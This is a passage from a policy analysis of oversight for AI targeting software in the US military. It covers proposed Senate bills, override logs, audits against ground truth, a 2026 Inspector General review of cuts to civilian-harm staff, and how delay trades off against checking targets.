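Several of the bills would preserve records. Senator Mark Kelly's would retain records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. But according to Just Security, most proposals focus on technical failures, and few would require anyone to monitor over-reliance or civilian harm. If an officer wrongly trusts an old record that the software displayed correctly, the incident might never enter a repository of system failures.

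Logs of overrides and review times would fill part of that gap. They would have to record the software's recommendation, the evidence the officer opened, her decision and who changed the result. Such logs can distort behaviour if superiors set targets based on them. An officer who must reject at least 5% of recommendations can meet the quota by rejecting correct ones. The logs are therefore most useful to an auditor who also knows which recommendations were mistaken.

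Auditors could start by checking a random sample of outputs against ground truth. If they check 60 and find no mistakes, an error rate above 5% is unlikely. If they find several, the commander has a reason to tighten checks or stop using the system for that task.

Permission to use the system could then expire unless a new audit supported it. According to the officers, one sample check in Gaza led to standing permission, which continued after the army lowered the threshold for selecting people. Under a renewal rule, changing the threshold would have suspended permission until staff had sampled the newly added names. New software, a new theatre or a new kind of target should have the same effect. A summer audit of Maven, for example, would have been a poor basis for using it in winter. In an early test, it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and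 its accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill offers one possible standard. It would ban autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and the defence secretary could waive the ban only if the system made no more errors than trained people doing a similar job. The Senate's defence bill kept the ban but dropped the waiver. The same standard would be a sensible minimum for software that recommends targets, but it ignores volume. Software as accurate as people will still cause more wrong strikes if it increases the number of strikes.

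The table separates proposals from measures that armed forces have used, and gives the most relevant evidence for each.

| Remedy | Status | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification standards | In use, but a test based on planted errors is a proposal | Training experiments, mostly with civilians and over short periods |
| Limits on tempo or workload | Proposal | Indirect, from laboratory studies of people with one task or several |
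| Independent re-verification | In use | Individual errors caught, with no count of those missed |
| Labels for machine-made content | Proposal | Experiments on how people react to the source, with mixed results |
| Logs of overrides and review times | Proposal that goes beyond the general audit logs and targeting records in some Senate bills | Indirect, since logs reveal behaviour but do not correct it |
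| Audits against ground truth | Tried once in Gaza, by officers' accounts | That sample measured error, but staff then relaxed their checks |
| Permission that expires | Proposal | None beyond the reasoning given here |

None of the evidence in the right-hand column measures whether a remedy reduced wrong strikes. An armed force could test this by introducing a remedy in some units before others and comparing how many planted errors each group caught.

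### The inspector general's review

Audits depend on someone finding out what happened after a strike. In the US military, that work falls largely to civilian-harm staff, and the Pentagon cut their numbers and tools before the war with Iran. The DoD Office of Inspector General published its review of their work on 13 May 2026. The review examined the 2022 plan, which set 11 objectives and 133 actions to be completed by the end of September 2025.

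By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives (the review gives both numbers) and partly completed the others. It had updated its doctrine, hired specialists and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. That month, officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but many parts of the department had already stopped work. The steering committee had stopped meeting, specialists had left or changed jobs, and the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives by the deadline.

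The objective closest to automation bias was to reduce target misidentification and cognitive bias. The review found that commands still needed clear, standardised training on bias, and that the Joint Staff had not standardised how confident intelligence staff must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. One command could therefore accept a level of doubt that another would reject. Confidence scores from software would raise the same problem, because someone has to decide what score is high enough.

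The Army also stopped paying for a shared platform for data on civilian harm. The platform's value is hard to judge because one part of the review describes it as on track for use in October 2025, while another reports that user tests had found it unusable. The Intercept (2026) noted that the review appeared the same day the commander of the Iran war told Congress that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. A working platform might have helped corroborate them, but the United States would also have needed people to investigate.

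Cutting the number of investigators can make a targeting system look more accurate than it is. If 50 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and investigators discover 30 of them, the apparent error rate is 3%. If staff cuts leave investigators able to discover only five, the apparent rate falls to 0.5%, although the true rate is still 5%. The lower figure would not justify faster approvals, because it results from the staff cuts rather than from any improvement in the software.

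Even before the cuts, the Pentagon had no agreed way to tell whether its plan was working. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended performance goals and measures for the plan, but the Pentagon did not agree. The inspector general's review is similarly limited because it mostly assesses whether officials carried out the actions, not whether fewer civilians died. Its fieldwork ended in September 2025, so it also cannot show how the cuts affected the strike on the Minab school.

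The department disputes that it is breaking the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said it had named a responsible official and that the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance and the Center to perform specific tasks. An appointment, like an approval, is evidence that someone holds the responsibility, not that they are carrying it out.

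The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, which federal law requires. Critics go further. A Just Security analysis describes the Pentagon as violating both the policy and the law, and Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of harm assessments, told The Intercept (2026) that the Center had "little to no influence" on operations. Bryant has inside knowledge, but he also has a grievance, because he was one of more than 30 people the department pushed out.

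### When delay costs lives

Officers have a serious objection to slower checks, which is that an enemy launcher may fire during the delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for policy attention to autonomous targeting, accepts that software can process information faster than any human team. Patriot's history in 2003 also supports the objection, because requiring outside approval for every launch largely took the system out of combat.

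The harm from delay varies greatly between targets. If an hour spent checking 100 suspected mobile launchers lets four of them fire first, and each attack kills three people, the delay leads to 12 deaths. If the check also prevents five mistaken strikes that would each have killed four people, it saves 20 lives. With twice as many launches, the delay would lead to 24 deaths, more than the check prevented. This calculation counts deaths on both sides equally, which a commander responsible for his own troops might not do.

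An hour's delay usually does little harm when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. Staff can also check such targets before a war begins. The record for the Minab school had been wrong for years, so staff could have corrected it before the war without slowing the first day of the campaign. In urgent cases, forces can prepare an operation while someone checks the intelligence, as they did with the Chinese ship.

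Mistakes also hurt military operations. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the DoD Office of Inspector General that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their normal duties. They also warned that cutting work on civilian harm could increase local resistance and prolong conflicts. A count of the lives that delay puts at risk should include the people who die because a war lasts longer, though nobody can estimate that number well.

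Summers accepts that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and argues that they should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree which judgements must remain human before the systems are fully integrated. One starting point is British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. Software might help the legal adviser find facts, but the policy adviser has to weigh consequences such as losing an ally's support, and no fixed rule exists for doing so.

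Rules could differ according to how long the decision to strike can wait. A crew under missile attack might act on the software's classification at once, while a headquarters would need a recent, independent check before striking a fixed site. The first rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down also believed they were under attack. Air defence needs safeguards that are in place before an alarm, such as classification criteria that match the local threat and identification equipment tested that day.
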